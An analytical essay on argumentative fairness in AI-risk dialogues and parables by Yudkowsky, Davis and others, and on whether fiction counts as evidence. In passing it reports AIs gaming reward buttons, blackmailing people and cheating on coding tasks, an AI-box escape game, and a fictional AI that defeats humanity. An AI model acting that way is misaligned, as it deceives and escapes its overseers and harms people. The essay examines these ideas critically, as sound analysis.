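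Aikin and Casey argue that weak and invented opponents are often legitimate, especially in teaching. Amber and Alfonso look like hollow men, since Yudkowsky made them up, but if that alone put him at fault, every writer of fictional dialogues would be at fault too, including Aikin and Casey. Logic textbooks are full of arguments that few sensible people would make, because the student needs to recognize a type of mistake, whoever makes it. A music teacher may exaggerate and tell a student that she sounds like a tortured cat so that she notices she is out of tune.

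In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, such moves become fallacies when the arguer uses them to close a discussion too early and to make the other side look unfit to take part in it. So it isn't enough to ask whether a skeptic is weak. One can ask three questions about a skeptic's line:

1. Does anybody hold this view?
2. Is it the best view on that side, with the best reasons for it?
3. Does the author claim to have dealt with opponents in general, or lead the reader to think so?

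If Yudkowsky attributes to his opponents a view that none of them holds, he has built a straw man. If some of them do hold it, but others have a much better one, he has built a weak man, provided that he also draws the general conclusion. If he draws only a narrow conclusion, a weak skeptic may be no worse than an exercise in a textbook. (Humbali, who shares his dialogue with real people, and Trapaucius raise further problems.)

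### Amber

By this test, Yudkowsky's password file example is fair. Plenty of beginners would encrypt the file and hide the key, and Coral concludes only that hashing the passwords is better. However, a commenter called niconiconi pointed out some years later, under MIRI's first dialogue, that the idea of several keys has a stronger version. Cryptographers can split a key into shares and give them to different trustees, so that an attacker needs most or all of them.

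A single bug could expose seven keys stored on one computer, but not seven shares that trustees keep on unrelated systems. If an attacker needs all seven shares and has a one-in-ten chance of getting each, his chance of success really is about one in ten million. Niconiconi thought this kind of redundancy showed deep security mindset, but accepted Coral's criticism of keys that share a filesystem. It is fair to correct Amber's mistake, though a reader could come away thinking that splitting a secret is always amateurish.

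Amber does better when Coral describes security mindset as something she can't fully put into words. Amber says she is "slightly skeptical" of an ineffable ability that some people have and others don't. She replies "Fine, go on" after Coral interrupts with a comparison to programming, which some children pick up at five from a page of code and some adults struggle with at twenty-five.

Maxwell held much the same view as Amber but was less willing to drop it. He reported that the exam scores in his security course had one peak, whereas he would have expected two if people either had the talent or lacked it. That isn't strong evidence, since an exam may mostly test what students have memorized. But Coral had offered only an analogy, and Amber could have asked her for evidence. Yudkowsky gives his skeptic a serious objection and then has her drop it after one answer, so a reader may wrongly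 think that Coral has met it.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* calls the opposite practice, making somebody's argument better than it was, "iron manning". In one of its examples, a student named Alfredo objects to John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Alfredo can't see how people who know nothing about themselves could know what they want. His professor turns this into a deeper objection, that Rawls ignores how our relations with other people make us who we are. Coral also restates what Amber says, but she nearly always moves it closer to her own view, and nobody in the dialogue turns Amber's doubts into a better case for doubting Coral.

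Amber's objections get worse in MIRI's sequel, but real companies do put off security until after the prototype, as her company plans to. Maxwell quoted the investor Paul Graham, who in 2005 advised start-ups to ignore heavy-duty security at first. Graham saw the first version of a product as a way of finding out what the product should be, and thought security gets in the way. He granted that adding it later is a pain, but thought it worse to build something so big and rigid that it never becomes anything users want. In the dialogue, Coral names Graham as the one investor who might be able to recognize an executive with security mindset.

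Amber makes part of this case. She says that a security plan would probably turn out to be wrong, because the company doesn't yet know what it will be securing. Coral makes the good point that start-ups' business plans always turn out to be wrong too, but founders still write them to check that their beliefs are consistent, decide which to test first, and notice when one has failed. Graham might have replied that a plan takes little effort to write, while the security work it calls for can put a young company out of business. But Amber has already weakened her case by mentioning that people at the company complain about regulation over lunch and asking whether that counts as thinking about it.

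By the end of the dialogue, Amber is asking whether it is really so hard to give people rare mental skills "by talking at them", and telling Coral to think positively. Nobody would defend this position in those words. Amber's last lines are jokes that some readers will enjoy, but they come when Coral is making her most controversial claims and would benefit from a capable opponent.

### Mr. Topaz, who never speaks

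Readers found Topaz believable. One commenter on MIRI's sequel noted that companies that pay outsiders to find bugs often refuse to pay for ones the person in charge considers unimportant. Maxwell had joined a company shortly after it suffered a major data breach. It hired expensive consultants to review its code but didn't take one of the most basic steps that would have stopped the same flaw from recurring. He blamed incentives, saying that nobody gets promoted for quietly preventing an attack.

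His explanation suggests a more sensible Topaz than the one Coral condemns, and other readers suggested others. A former fraud-prevention consultant wondered whether companies were making a mistake at all. A bank may lose a predictable amount to fraud each year, a tiny fraction of its costs, and reasonably decide that the precautions its experts want would cost more than they save. If the experts were right, this commenter thought, the world's financial system should be about to collapse. Somebody replied that small holes can grow unexpectedly, and that the bank's calm might reflect its incentives as much as the real risk. Amber and Coral never discuss this trade-off, though Coral does accept that fixing bugs as they turn up is fine if the software is offline, handles no money and can't hurt anyone.

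In another commenter's extension of the story, Mr. Beryl has an idea for a safer drone with rotors and wants to discuss it with drone safety researchers. Some of them work only on drones powered by solid-fuel rockets. The others study drones without mass or friction, and won't consider real ones until they have stopped the ideal ones from going faster than light. The massless drones are presumably a dig at the idealized problems MIRI was working on. Nobody answers Beryl's questions about rotors, so he has to build a demonstration to get anyone's attention, and ends up on the same path as Topaz. But Beryl builds his prototype despite caring about safety, while Topaz worries that somebody else will make merchant drones first and misuse them, and hardly at all that his own might go wrong.

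Some readers also thought that Coral had overlooked a practical solution. One asked why the company couldn't open up a sandboxed version of its drones and pay people to break it. Another complained that Coral "isn't trying very hard to be helpful" and said she could have suggested a bounty of $10 million for each security hole. This commenter suspected that she didn't because she was really talking about AI that might suddenly become far more powerful. Paying people to find flaws is reasonable for drones, which can fail in a test without much harm, but it is less reassuring for a system that might leave no chance to recover from its first serious failure. Coral's advice suits that kind of system, so she can seem oddly unhelpful to a reader who thinks the conversation is about drones.

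The sequel does badly on the third question. Topaz is a weak man, although Amber often isn't. Coral says that people who don't show even ordinary paranoia without prompting "cannot do security, period", and she thinks there is no point in arguing with Topaz because he lacks a mental ability. This fits both parts of Aikin and Casey's description of the fallacy, unless Coral is right about the ability. She does say several times that Amber may have described Topaz unfairly. But the insider who replied to Maxwell agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence that security mindset is often untrainable. He thought Yudkowsky wanted to bring the hypothesis to readers' attention, not defend it in detail. A writer can reasonably do that, but shouldn't then rely on the hypothesis to dismiss a whole class of people.

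### Alfonso

Alfonso's questions pass the first part of the test, because outsiders had asked MIRI the same things, as Soares reported before the dialogue came out. On the second part, commenters soon found something better for him to say, and one of them wrote it as new dialogue. In that version, Alfonso observes that the first planes crashed often and that engineers improved them by combining theory with experiment, and he asks why rockets to the Moon shouldn't develop in the same way. Beth replies that the first rocket to fly very high and miss will have enough power to destroy the Earth, the Moon and the Sun. Alfonso finds this far-fetched, and soon afterwards says that the analogy is getting a bit strained.

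A reviewer in LessWrong's annual review made the same criticism at length. The reviewer argued that by leaving out the danger of a failed launch, Yudkowsky had given skeptics a strong objection that no character could answer, because the answer depends on how AI differs from rockets. The reviewer then wrote a short debate between a "MIRI-Skeptic" and a "MIRI-Defender". The skeptic proposes studying AIs that are only slightly smarter than people, behind security measures that only a much smarter AI would be expected to break. The defender answers that researchers have no theoretical reason to expect a very clever AI to behave like a slightly clever one. He adds that Yudkowsky has played an AI locked in a box, able only to communicate, and that the person guarding him twice let him out. The skeptic begins another objection, but the reviewer defers that discussion.

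The skeptic in that fragment is a much tougher opponent than Alfonso. He accepts that a superintelligent AI would be too dangerous to study by trial and error, and proposes a way around the difficulty. The defender has to answer him with claims about AI that a reader might dispute, while Beth can answer Alfonso with facts about motion that every reader already accepts.

An insider, probably Bensinger again, defended the rocket dialogue on different grounds, saying it was meant to clarify how MIRI thought about alignment, not to argue that MIRI was right. If the piece is only a description, Alfonso needs to ask the questions that bring out MIRI's view, and readers shouldn't expect him to argue hard against it. Another commenter similarly said that Yudkowsky was using rockets to describe a kind of work that had been hard to describe, not arguing that aligning AI was important because aligning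 rockets was.

Some readers did take the dialogue as an introduction. The annual reviewer, a fan of MIRI who doubted its approach, thought it was a good one but said it had neither raised nor lowered his opinion of MIRI. Others took it as an argument. One was frightened to realize how far researchers were from a solution, and someone explained that Yudkowsky was probably illustrating the kind of difficulty, not its size. Another thought the dialogue was meant to convince people that alignment needed solving at all.

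The defense works for the cannonball. Beth can explain why somebody might study an impossible cannon without proving that the study will succeed, and Alfonso's incomprehension is useful there. The defense works less well when she says present ideas have approximately zero chance of success. Readers can see that she is right about rockets, and the dialogue encourages them to apply her estimate to AI, where informed people disagree with it. If Yudkowsky wanted only to report MIRI's opinion, he could have let Alfonso remain unconvinced for a good reason.

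### Whose objections are obvious?

Maxwell's other complaint about the sequel was that a non-expert like him could think of strong objections that Yudkowsky didn't seem to have considered. One objection drew on PayPal, whose founders hadn't expected fraud to be a problem and then succeeded largely because they became so good at fighting it. Maxwell asked whether one of them, Max Levchin, had security mindset. If he didn't, then a company can succeed at security without it. If he did, then people who have it may not show it at the start, and Coral can't safely judge Topaz from one remark. PayPal's success doesn't show that Topaz's chances were good, but Coral had put them at one in a million, and Maxwell asked whether she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once.

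Maxwell also objected to Coral's claim that, in a secure operating system, every part that an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does every part that interacts with those. His example was Qubes, an operating system that is meant to avoid this by running programs in separate compartments. To a first approximation, its engineers need to get only the layer between the compartments exactly right. Another commenter admired Qubes but pointed out that it can't protect valuable data inside a flawed program. He added that its leaders were brilliant security specialists, free to sacrifice speed and convenience, which was what Coral had said such a project needed. Maxwell agreed with him about the leaders. So Maxwell may have been right to dispute one of Coral's claims, though his example supported another. Amber's objections hardly ever have this kind of mixed result.

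The insider's main reply was that people disagree about which objections are obvious. Suppose Alice thinks objections A and B are obvious, Bob thinks B and C are, and Carol thinks C and D are. If the author has room to answer only two, most readers will feel he has left out something obvious. If he tries to answer more, most readers will wonder why he is wasting time on objections they consider trivial or straw men. The table shows the result for each possible pair.

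| Author answers | Alice still misses | Bob still misses | Carol still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | nothing | C | C and D |
| A and C | B | B | D |
| A and D | B | B and C | C |
| B and C | A | nothing | D |
| B and D | A | C | C |
| C and D | A and B | B | nothing |

The insider was right that at least two of the three readers will always be dissatisfied. Somebody could complain that any dialogue of reasonable length ignores an obvious objection, so the complaint is weak evidence that the author chose badly. But some choices are better than others. Answering B and C leaves two gaps in total, while answering A and D leaves four, and an author can find out which objections are common by asking people. The example also leaves out how strong the objections are. If C would refute the argument and the others wouldn't, the author should answer C even if only Carol has thought of it.

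Yudkowsky also had more space than the example suggests. The two security-mindset dialogues take about 49 minutes to read. Cutting them by a third, as Sotala suggested, would have made room for about 16 minutes of better objections. The readers who wanted less repetition and those who wanted stronger opposition were, to some extent, asking for the same revision.

Maxwell answered that an author can also change an argument so that it no longer invites an objection. He took Coral's example of websites that require numbers and punctuation instead of measuring how unpredictable a password is. A website can't measure this from the password alone. Suppose a user's software picks at random from all strings of 6 to 20 letters and digits, which gives about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, or 119 bits of entropy. Those strings include "Password123" and a row of ten a's, and a website that receives either one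 can't determine whether it was generated randomly or chosen out of laziness. Maxwell suggested that Coral could have asked why nobody had written a good free program for estimating password strength. That would have made her point about neglect without accusing programmers of ignoring an easy solution.

Maxwell also complained that Yudkowsky was too selective about whose criticism he took seriously. A member with years of experience in community organizing defended Yudkowsky, saying that he himself had once spent more than 70% of his working time answering every critic. He thought it would have been better to tally common confusions and then write one careful piece about them, which he believed was mostly what Yudkowsky did. On this account, Amber is a collection of frequent mistakes, which would explain why she seems familiar to many readers and disappointing to the best informed. Collecting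 frequent mistakes is a good way to design a lesson but a poor way to find out whether Coral is right, because the most frequent objections needn't be the strongest.

Under MIRI's first dialogue, a commenter called tristanm made a game of predicting objections, and expected that somebody might defend websites that require special characters. He thought even a good defense wouldn't matter, because the passwords only illustrated a way of thinking. He attributed such objections to excessive modesty, arguing that people who are reluctant to challenge experts seize on errors of detail in anybody who does. An argument can survive the loss of an example, as he says, but Coral presents the websites as visible proof that people with security mindset are rare, so the detail matters here. Adopting an explanation that attributes any objection to the critic's personality also lets a defender avoid finding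 out whether the objection is correct.

The insider also warned critics not to raise objections on behalf of imaginary readers, because discussions often go wrong when "hypothetical disagreements take the place of actual disagreements". Maxwell at least knew which of his objections he believed, but the same warning applies to the whole genre, where an author invents the skeptic.

### Simplicia and Doomimir

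In 2023 and 2024, Zack M. Davis, another member of LessWrong, published a series of dialogues between Simplicia, who is optimistic about AI alignment, and Doomimir, who thinks that humanity is in terrible trouble. Her name recalls Galileo's Simplicio and his is a joke about doom, so Davis makes fun of both. Doomimir's views are close to Yudkowsky's, but Davis lets the other side argue back, which is unusual in dialogues that present those views.

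In one exchange, Simplicia and Doomimir discuss training AI systems on human ratings of their answers. Simplicia recalls old thought experiments in which an AI searches every possible program for the one that gets the most presses of a reward button. She agrees that such an AI might seize the button or trick people into pressing it. But she points out that real training strengthens steps that have earned reward, often with a penalty for straying far from what the original model would have written. Since the original model learned by imitating people, she thinks a little of this training may well produce a helpful and honest assistant. Doomimir answers that of course it seems to work, because the training selects for whatever seems good to her. He says early humans would also have seemed to be trying to leave as many descendants as possible.

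Simplicia knows the standard arguments for pessimism and has a specific reason to think they don't apply to current systems, while Doomimir has a specific reason to distrust her evidence. The moderator who curated "The Standard Analogy", the third dialogue in the series, said that Davis was producing the kind of dialogue that can "justify the genre". The moderator thought it gave readers a contrast between two positions that an essay wouldn't, and a coherence that real conversations lack because people talk past each other. The moderator also praised Davis for linking to his sources, which lets readers check whether anybody holds a given view.

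Even so, the same moderator, who shared much of Doomimir's outlook, thought his portrayal was a bit unfair. Doomimir laughs, crows and flies into rages. A reader pointed out that he also fails to mention the important danger that an AI may understand its own situation during training.

This reader was harder on Simplicia. The reader thought she should have attacked the theory behind Doomimir's pessimism instead of repeatedly pointing to progress in making AI behave like people. That theory predicts that any sufficiently powerful mind will single-mindedly pursue some goal, and the AI systems of the time didn't look much like that. Another reader wondered whether Simplicia thought that the problem might plausibly be forgiving, and that this was enough to justify building advanced AI. The reader then asked the first question of the straw-man test, "Does any real person in the AI risk debate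 have a position like this?"

So an author who tries to be fair to both sides gets some of the same complaints as Yudkowsky. This supports the insider's claim that people will never agree on which arguments a character ought to make. It also suggests that a weak skeptic needn't be a sign of contempt, because a single author can give the characters only the arguments he has thought of, and he may have missed the best one.

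The omissions do less harm in Davis's dialogues because neither speaker wins. A reader who notices that Simplicia has missed her best argument can supply it and continue the debate. But when Amber or Alfonso objects, the expert usually has an answer, and readers may assume that it would also answer a better objection.

Davis also replied to critics in the comments, writing in Simplicia's voice. She accepted much of the classical argument about superintelligence in the long run, but thought the long run was still far off. She argued that if people could first get AI that did a lot of useful thinking for them, that would change both what they should do now and what kind of superintelligence they were likely to end up with. One reader found this uncomfortably close to their own position. This reply states her disagreement with Doomimir more directly than much of what she says in the dialogue.

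## Can a story stand in for evidence?

Davis lets neither of his speakers win, but Yudkowsky usually lets the expert win. A stronger skeptic wouldn't entirely remove the expert's advantage, because readers know things that the characters don't. When Beth suspects that a rocket pointed at the Moon will miss, readers know she is right. When Klurl worries that creatures with bows and arrows might have nuclear weapons 20,000 years later, readers know that humans did develop them. Both characters therefore seem to have good judgment, and Yudkowsky wants readers to trust similar judgments about AI, even though nobody knows the outcome yet.

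Yudkowsky himself named the mistake that readers could make here "generalization from fictional evidence", a phrase he first used in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. It means treating an event in a story as if it showed how the real world behaves. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007), he complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They didn't believe the films, but they asked about nuclear war as if building a smart AI had already caused one on some other planet.

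Yudkowsky thought that even the most careful science fiction couldn't replace analysis, because a novelist can't write "I don't know". He illustrated this with a few lines about a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%. A real novelist has to pick one. Yudkowsky also admitted that he had treated fiction as evidence himself. When somebody cited one of Vernor Vinge's characters as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that the character didn't exist and that the only fact available was that Vinge had chosen to write him that way.

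### How much an ending can show

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this more exact. The reader multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and then reads an account in which the claim proves true. The table uses invented figures.

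| Who wrote the account | Chance of this ending if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author who chose the ending to suit his argument | 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |
| A novelist who tries to be realistic but is often wrong | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| A reporter describing what happened | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |

Yudkowsky belongs in the first row, because readers learn only what he believes from his choice of ending, and most of them knew that before they started reading. He does believe what he writes and has thought about AI for a long time, but that isn't enough to put him in the second row.

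A dialogue can still contain a good argument, which a reader can check separately from the story. It can also mention a real fact or raise a possibility the reader had never considered. One reader of the rocket dialogue had already stopped believing that MIRI was working on specific faults it expected in future AI systems, but had no other explanation for its research. The dialogue gave him one, and he didn't need the story to provide evidence because he was learning what MIRI's view was, not whether it was correct.

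### The cannonball with hindsight

Nobody launches anything in the rocket dialogue, so the only support for Beth's position is what readers remember of physics. She is modest about her research. She tells Alfonso that an orbiting cannonball might teach her something fundamental about the heavens, then adds, "Or maybe not!" But readers have heard of Newton, so they already know her research is on the right track.

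If Beth's colleagues were studying the aether, the substance physicists once thought carried light, she could still tell Alfonso that everyone is confused, that her institute wants to become less confused, and that he expects too direct a connection with finished rockets. Most readers would then take Alfonso's side. Soares acknowledged this problem in his essay on the same analogy. He wrote that it is easy in hindsight to tell early researchers to invent calculus and study gravity, but at the time those subjects would have had to compete with fruitless ones such as aether and Aristotle's physics. The dialogue includes no such competing subjects. Yudkowsky could have written it whether MIRI's work on tiling agents would turn out to be like calculus or like aether, so it can't help readers decide which the work resembles.

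In January 2020, the annual reviewer who invented the MIRI-Skeptic thought that the analogy had unintentionally "stacked the deck" for MIRI, because Beth keeps making scientific statements that readers know to be true. The reviewer accepted that MIRI's mathematics was probably correct too, but expected doubters to find this habit smug. No character could answer the objection that people will learn about conditions in space when they start launching things into it, which sounds more efficient than worrying about cannonballs.

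The reviewer found another difference that favors Beth. Engineers can control a rocket's thrust, so someone who understands how objects move through space knows nearly everything needed to aim one. The reviewer couldn't see what would correspond to thrust in an AI. An AI's behavior depends on how it makes decisions, what its goals are, and what it perceives of a world it may understand far better than its makers do. A theory of good decision-making covers only part of this. To make the comparison fairer, the reviewer suggested that Beth's colleagues should also be unsure what is up there and what exactly the Moon is, though this would make the story much more tangled. The reviewer didn't consider these faults serious for readers new to the subject.

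Shminux, the commenter who had written new lines for Alfonso in 2018, had a related complaint. Beth calls rocket alignment the most urgent problem because it will probably take the longest to solve. Shminux asked why that made it urgent if engineers could solve the other problems first, let rockets fly in every direction for a while, and work on aiming later. The answer depends on how dangerous a failed launch is, which Yudkowsky had left out.

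Ben Pace answered that other writers had argued elsewhere for getting AI right the first time. He liked the physicist Max Tegmark's version, in which people could recover from many mistakes with fire and far fewer with nuclear weapons, and might not recover from any with advanced AI. Like Bensinger, he thought Yudkowsky was only describing a type of research, which would excuse the omission. But Beth also makes a claim about what people should do first, and her stated reason doesn't support it if they can learn safely from failed launches.

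Another commenter agreed with Pace, arguing that people can solve hard problems without many disasters because they landed a spacecraft on the Moon on the second attempt and astronauts on the first. The early record was worse than that. The Soviet probe Luna 1 missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometers in January 1959, and Luna 2 hit it that September, but several other Soviet rockets had failed soon after launch. The history partly supports both characters, since the engineers relied heavily on Newton's theory and also learned a good deal from failed rockets.

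### The same idea as an essay

A reader of the rocket dialogue found the analogy familiar and tracked down Soares's essay. Bensinger explained that the essay had begun as an attempt to rework an earlier draft of the dialogue. He thought the essay hadn't communicated the idea very well and that the dialogue did better, at least for readers who already knew that MIRI was a mathematics group with a taste for silly analogies.

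An essayist can admit uncertainty more easily than a novelist, and Soares does so several times. He allows that a civilization might reach space by trial and error, though not a chosen destination there. He wonders how much theory is enough, such as whether Beth's world would need Einstein's physics before attempting a landing or could manage with Newton's. He calls MIRI's approach one of several, much as people who wanted to reach the Moon might consider space elevators as well as rockets. He also proposes judging progress by whether researchers could program an extremely powerful computer to reliably pursue some simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Readers can dispute any of these points without first working out what a character or an object represents.

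Some readers did dispute the analogy. Under Soares's essay, one pointed out that rockets really did exist before calculus, since at least the tenth century, but couldn't reach the Moon until people had calculus, celestial mechanics and a great deal else. This reader thought the analogy supported a common criticism of MIRI, that it was working on safety long before anybody knew enough to do so usefully. Someone replied that MIRI wasn't trying to make the Saturn V safe centuries in advance. It was more like a group of medieval Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity, a difficult task but a much easier one. The two agreed about the history of rockets but disagreed about which part of it MIRI's work resembled, and the history can't settle that.

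The dialogue also confused some readers. One warned that people might not realize that Beth's world lacks Newton's physics, and Bensinger replied that the opening now hinted at this by mentioning a world "where science took a very different course". A later reader still missed that nobody in the story had calculus, and was very annoyed that Beth kept answering "not really" without explaining the physics. The 2020 reviewer understood the point but found it harder to translate rockets into AI than to read a direct case for MIRI's work. Another reader found a post by Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, "vastly clearer and more persuasive". The dialogue left this reader less convinced that MIRI's research was valuable, partly because real AI researchers would probably be much more competent than its spaceplane engineers. Others said they first understood MIRI through the dialogue. Bensinger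 may be right that it works better than the essay for many people, but nobody has compared the two on similar readers.

### What happens in "On Fleshling Safety"

The story begins when Trapaucius tells Klurl about an experiment. Billions of years ago, he seeded a planet with the simplest self-copying chemical he could design. When he last visited, 20,000 years ago, he found creatures there that sharpened stones and hunted with bows and arrows. Klurl says they had better go there at once.

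Trapaucius argues that the creatures can't have built nuclear weapons. Their muscles are too weak to turn a centrifuge, they die before they could learn all the necessary skills, and their brains run at a ten-millionth of a machine's speed. Klurl replies that they might find other sources of power and divide the work among many specialists. Even at roughly a hundred mental steps a second, they could take about 60 trillion steps in sequence over 20,000 years.

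The robots then argue at greater length about whether the creatures will obey. Trapaucius wants their precious metals, and expects them to hand these over once he reveals that he created them. Because he has seen children obey their parents, he concludes that the species is "korrigible", or willing to accept correction from its makers. Klurl thinks they may have other instincts, perhaps "love", "imitation" and "respect", that make them listen to their parents sometimes but wouldn't make them obey a strange robot.

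The robots arrive to find radio signals and thousands of nuclear missiles. Trapaucius is unimpressed, because the missiles can't take the ship by surprise, and he regards human religion as proof that people will do what their creator wants. The robots seize a woman named Karissa Sivar and order her to give right and wrong answers to sums, so they can learn how she behaves when she lies. She has often imagined being in this position, and she tenses her muscles whenever they tell her to answer incorrectly, so that they will look for the wrong signs. Later she persuades them to leave her a store of knowledge and come back another time.

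Humanity uses that knowledge to speed up its work on AI. Just before someone's system becomes superintelligent, a device inside a mountain explodes and kills everything on Earth. Trapaucius had unknowingly built the device during his first visit because an ancient intelligence had hidden a program in every robot to prevent rivals from emerging, so Klurl's precautions were never necessary.

No commenter seems to have taken this last twist as evidence that real AI will be safe, although it does support Trapaucius's argument that the universe is a comfortable place and that some filter would keep it that way. One reader noticed that he was right about his own galaxy and asked what might serve as the filter in ours. This reader's best guess was that people are moderately competent and often prevent disasters. Another thought people's record of preventing them was dismal, and that the world was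 arguably at greater risk from pandemics than in 2019. Both readers used the ending to raise a question about the real world, and looked for the answer outside the story.

### Was Klurl right by coincidence?

Veedrac, a LessWrong commenter, thought Yudkowsky had misused the dialogue format by making Klurl correct by coincidence, and wrote a parody to show how. In the parody, Twoicus fears that a random quantum circuit is about to print the number 8,888,888,888. Oneicus has run many such circuits and has never seen that number. Twoicus finds fault with his reasons, which get sillier until Oneicus insists that the answer must be exactly 147. The machine then prints 8,888,888,888, although Twoicus had shown only that Oneicus argues badly and never had any reason to expect that number.

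Veedrac thought an author could use this trick against almost any rule of thumb. The author finds a real case where the rule failed, has one character apply it to that case and another scoff, and then reveals what happened.

Another commenter defended the story, saying that Klurl mostly argues that Trapaucius is overconfident. On this reading, Klurl's examples of what the creatures might do are possibilities that Trapaucius shouldn't rule out, rather than predictions. The commenter thought that using familiar examples from Earth was perhaps Yudkowsky's only way to avoid fictional evidence. If he had invented a species with *Star Trek* technology, readers could have doubted that such technology was possible, but they can't doubt that humans built nuclear weapons.

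Veedrac replied that a story can be unfair even if everything in it happens in real life. People pray and people win lotteries, but a story about somebody who prays and then wins the lottery is still fictional evidence for the power of prayer. The defender agreed, but compared it with a story about somebody who fails to build a wooden table, takes a woodworking class, and succeeds on the next try. That story seems fair because classes usually help. Someone who thought most woodworking classes were useless would call it misleading, while applying the same rule about which stories are fair. The defender therefore suspected that Yudkowsky and his critics disagreed about how dangerous the robots' situation was, rather than about which stories are fair.

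The defender is right that readers judge both stories by what they already believe. This also means that the woodworking story, though fair, isn't evidence. A reader who wants to know how often the classes work has to find out what happened to real students.

It helps to judge what Klurl says about Trapaucius's reasoning separately from what he says about the danger. Trapaucius claims that the creatures can't possibly have nuclear weapons. Human history refutes him, and the defender is right that no invented example would have done so as well. But Trapaucius could have said instead that only one such planet in a thousand would develop them in time. Yudkowsky could have set the same story on Earth whether the true figure was one in a thousand or one in two, so the story can't help a reader choose between them. Real history doesn't help much either, because anybody able to read the story lives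 on a planet where nuclear weapons were developed.

Veedrac also asked why sharpened stones alarmed Klurl so much when beaver dams, spider webs, and ants that build traps with a fungus they grow did not. The defender knew of no other animal that deliberately made tools as impressive as handaxes, let alone bows. To justify the hurry, the defender quoted Klurl's proverb that nobody lives for a whole turn of the galaxy by "taking occasional small risks". This is a reasonable argument for raising the ship's shields, but it applies equally to a planet that turns out to be harmless. Veedrac wasn't satisfied with it, because Yudkowsky has said that his own worry about AI doesn't rest on small probabilities.

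Klurl's guesses are also suspiciously good. He suggests that the creatures may have invented markets, may have progressed from farming to metalworking to nuclear weapons, and may feel love and respect. The defender admitted that this could lead some readers to think such things are more predictable than they are, which would be bad, but couldn't see a simple change without an equally serious drawback. Another reader had suggested that Klurl make a few funny mistakes, such as guessing that children listen to their parents out of a compulsion to role-play, but admitted to being bad at inventing plausible errors. Even two or three mistakes would have made it much clearer that Klurl was listing possibilities.

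Another commenter argued that if Klurl can work out roughly what humans value just by thinking about natural selection, then the values of an evolved species aren't nearly as hard to predict as he claims. This commenter thought both robots were overconfident, in opposite directions, and that Yudkowsky had made Klurl seem essentially right. Veedrac makes the stronger argument on the main point. Yudkowsky shows that Trapaucius reasons badly, but readers are likely to credit Klurl with more foresight than his arguments justify.

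One of Klurl's better arguments doesn't depend on Earth. If natural selection favors korrigibility by 10 to 1 over each of 1,000 alternatives, korrigibility has a chance of 10 in 1,010, or about 1%. If there were only ten alternatives, and selection favored korrigibility by a trillion to one over the best of them, it would be almost certain. Klurl says Trapaucius keeps pointing out that a filter exists without showing it is strong enough. A reader can check this arithmetic without knowing how the story ends, but has to look elsewhere for the figures that apply to training a real AI. One commenter thought Klurl had given the best statement of the disagreement they had seen, and wished for "a quantitative justification grounded in reality".

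### The parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Several reviewers of the 2025 book wanted evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, examined the chapter that contains the book's main argument for expecting AIs to have goals nobody intended. They found a fictional dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens observing Earth, and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, Galvanic, that trains an AI called Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research" showing that present training methods produce alien motives. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and open their essay by saying that critics accuse them of working to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the argument.

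They wanted Yudkowsky and Soares to offer a theory that made testable predictions about existing systems, not to produce a hostile superintelligence. They acknowledged that the book's online appendix lists some real incidents, including AIs that blackmailed people or cheated on coding tasks, but thought this behavior looked human rather than alien.

The number of words given to the aliens doesn't show that the chapter's argument is wrong. Like Klurl, the aliens are invented observers of a real planet. The book argues that nobody could easily have predicted from evolution that humans would come to want things like ice cream. People really do want ice cream, so the important question is whether AI training resembles evolution closely enough for the argument to carry over. Barnett and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because natural selection can change only the genome, while AI training adjusts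 every connection in the network directly. A commenter replied that developers make those adjustments with a simple rule that would easily fit into DNA, so they have much less control than this suggests. That exchange could change a reader's mind about the book's argument, and it doesn't depend on the aliens.

The complaint about fiction is stronger against an analogy in the appendix, where Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether it would help if AI improved slowly. They compare AIs to dragons that somebody is trying to enslave, and say that however slowly the dragons grow, they will eventually "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues point out that since dragons don't exist, nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to handle. But they rely on an invented case of their own, which may be more realistic than the dragons but which nobody has observed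 either. In it, people use genetic engineering to make each generation of humans smarter. Barnett and colleagues expect problems to appear while the enhanced humans are still too weak to take over, so that everyone else has time to adjust.

Some readers of their essay thought they were asking for the wrong kind of support. One argued that dangerous behavior might not appear until systems were very capable, and that a logical argument for expecting it still counts as support. This is a fair reply to someone who accepts only experimental evidence, but a logical argument needs true premises, and a parable can't show that they are true.

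The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog complained that the book kept giving "metaphors and parables instead of arguments". Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, disagreed. He thought the book made simple arguments and then spent many words building intuitions, which he considered most useful for readers who know little about the subject. He conceded that the main text didn't fully explore whether the differences between evolution and AI training matter. He also thought non-experts were making a mistake if they finished this one short book as pessimistic as its authors.

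This modest defense seems right about why the parables are there. But the readers Harms has in mind are also the least likely to notice what a parable leaves out. An AI researcher who reads about the aliens can think of ways training differs from evolution and decide whether they matter, while a newcomer may not know that the two differ.

The book's longest story, which takes up one of its three parts, describes how a fictional AI called Sable defeats humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who shared many of the authors' worries, objected that a story made of so many unlikely events is itself very unlikely. If a story had ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time. The usual reply is that the authors present Sable's victory as only one way things might go, and that Sable tries several plans and keeps others in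 reserve. A different AI might win by different means, so an AI victory could be likely even if this story has almost no chance of coming true. Marcus's objection would count against the general claim only if every AI had to follow Sable's route. For the same reason, a reader who finds that route believable has learned very little about how likely an AI is to win.

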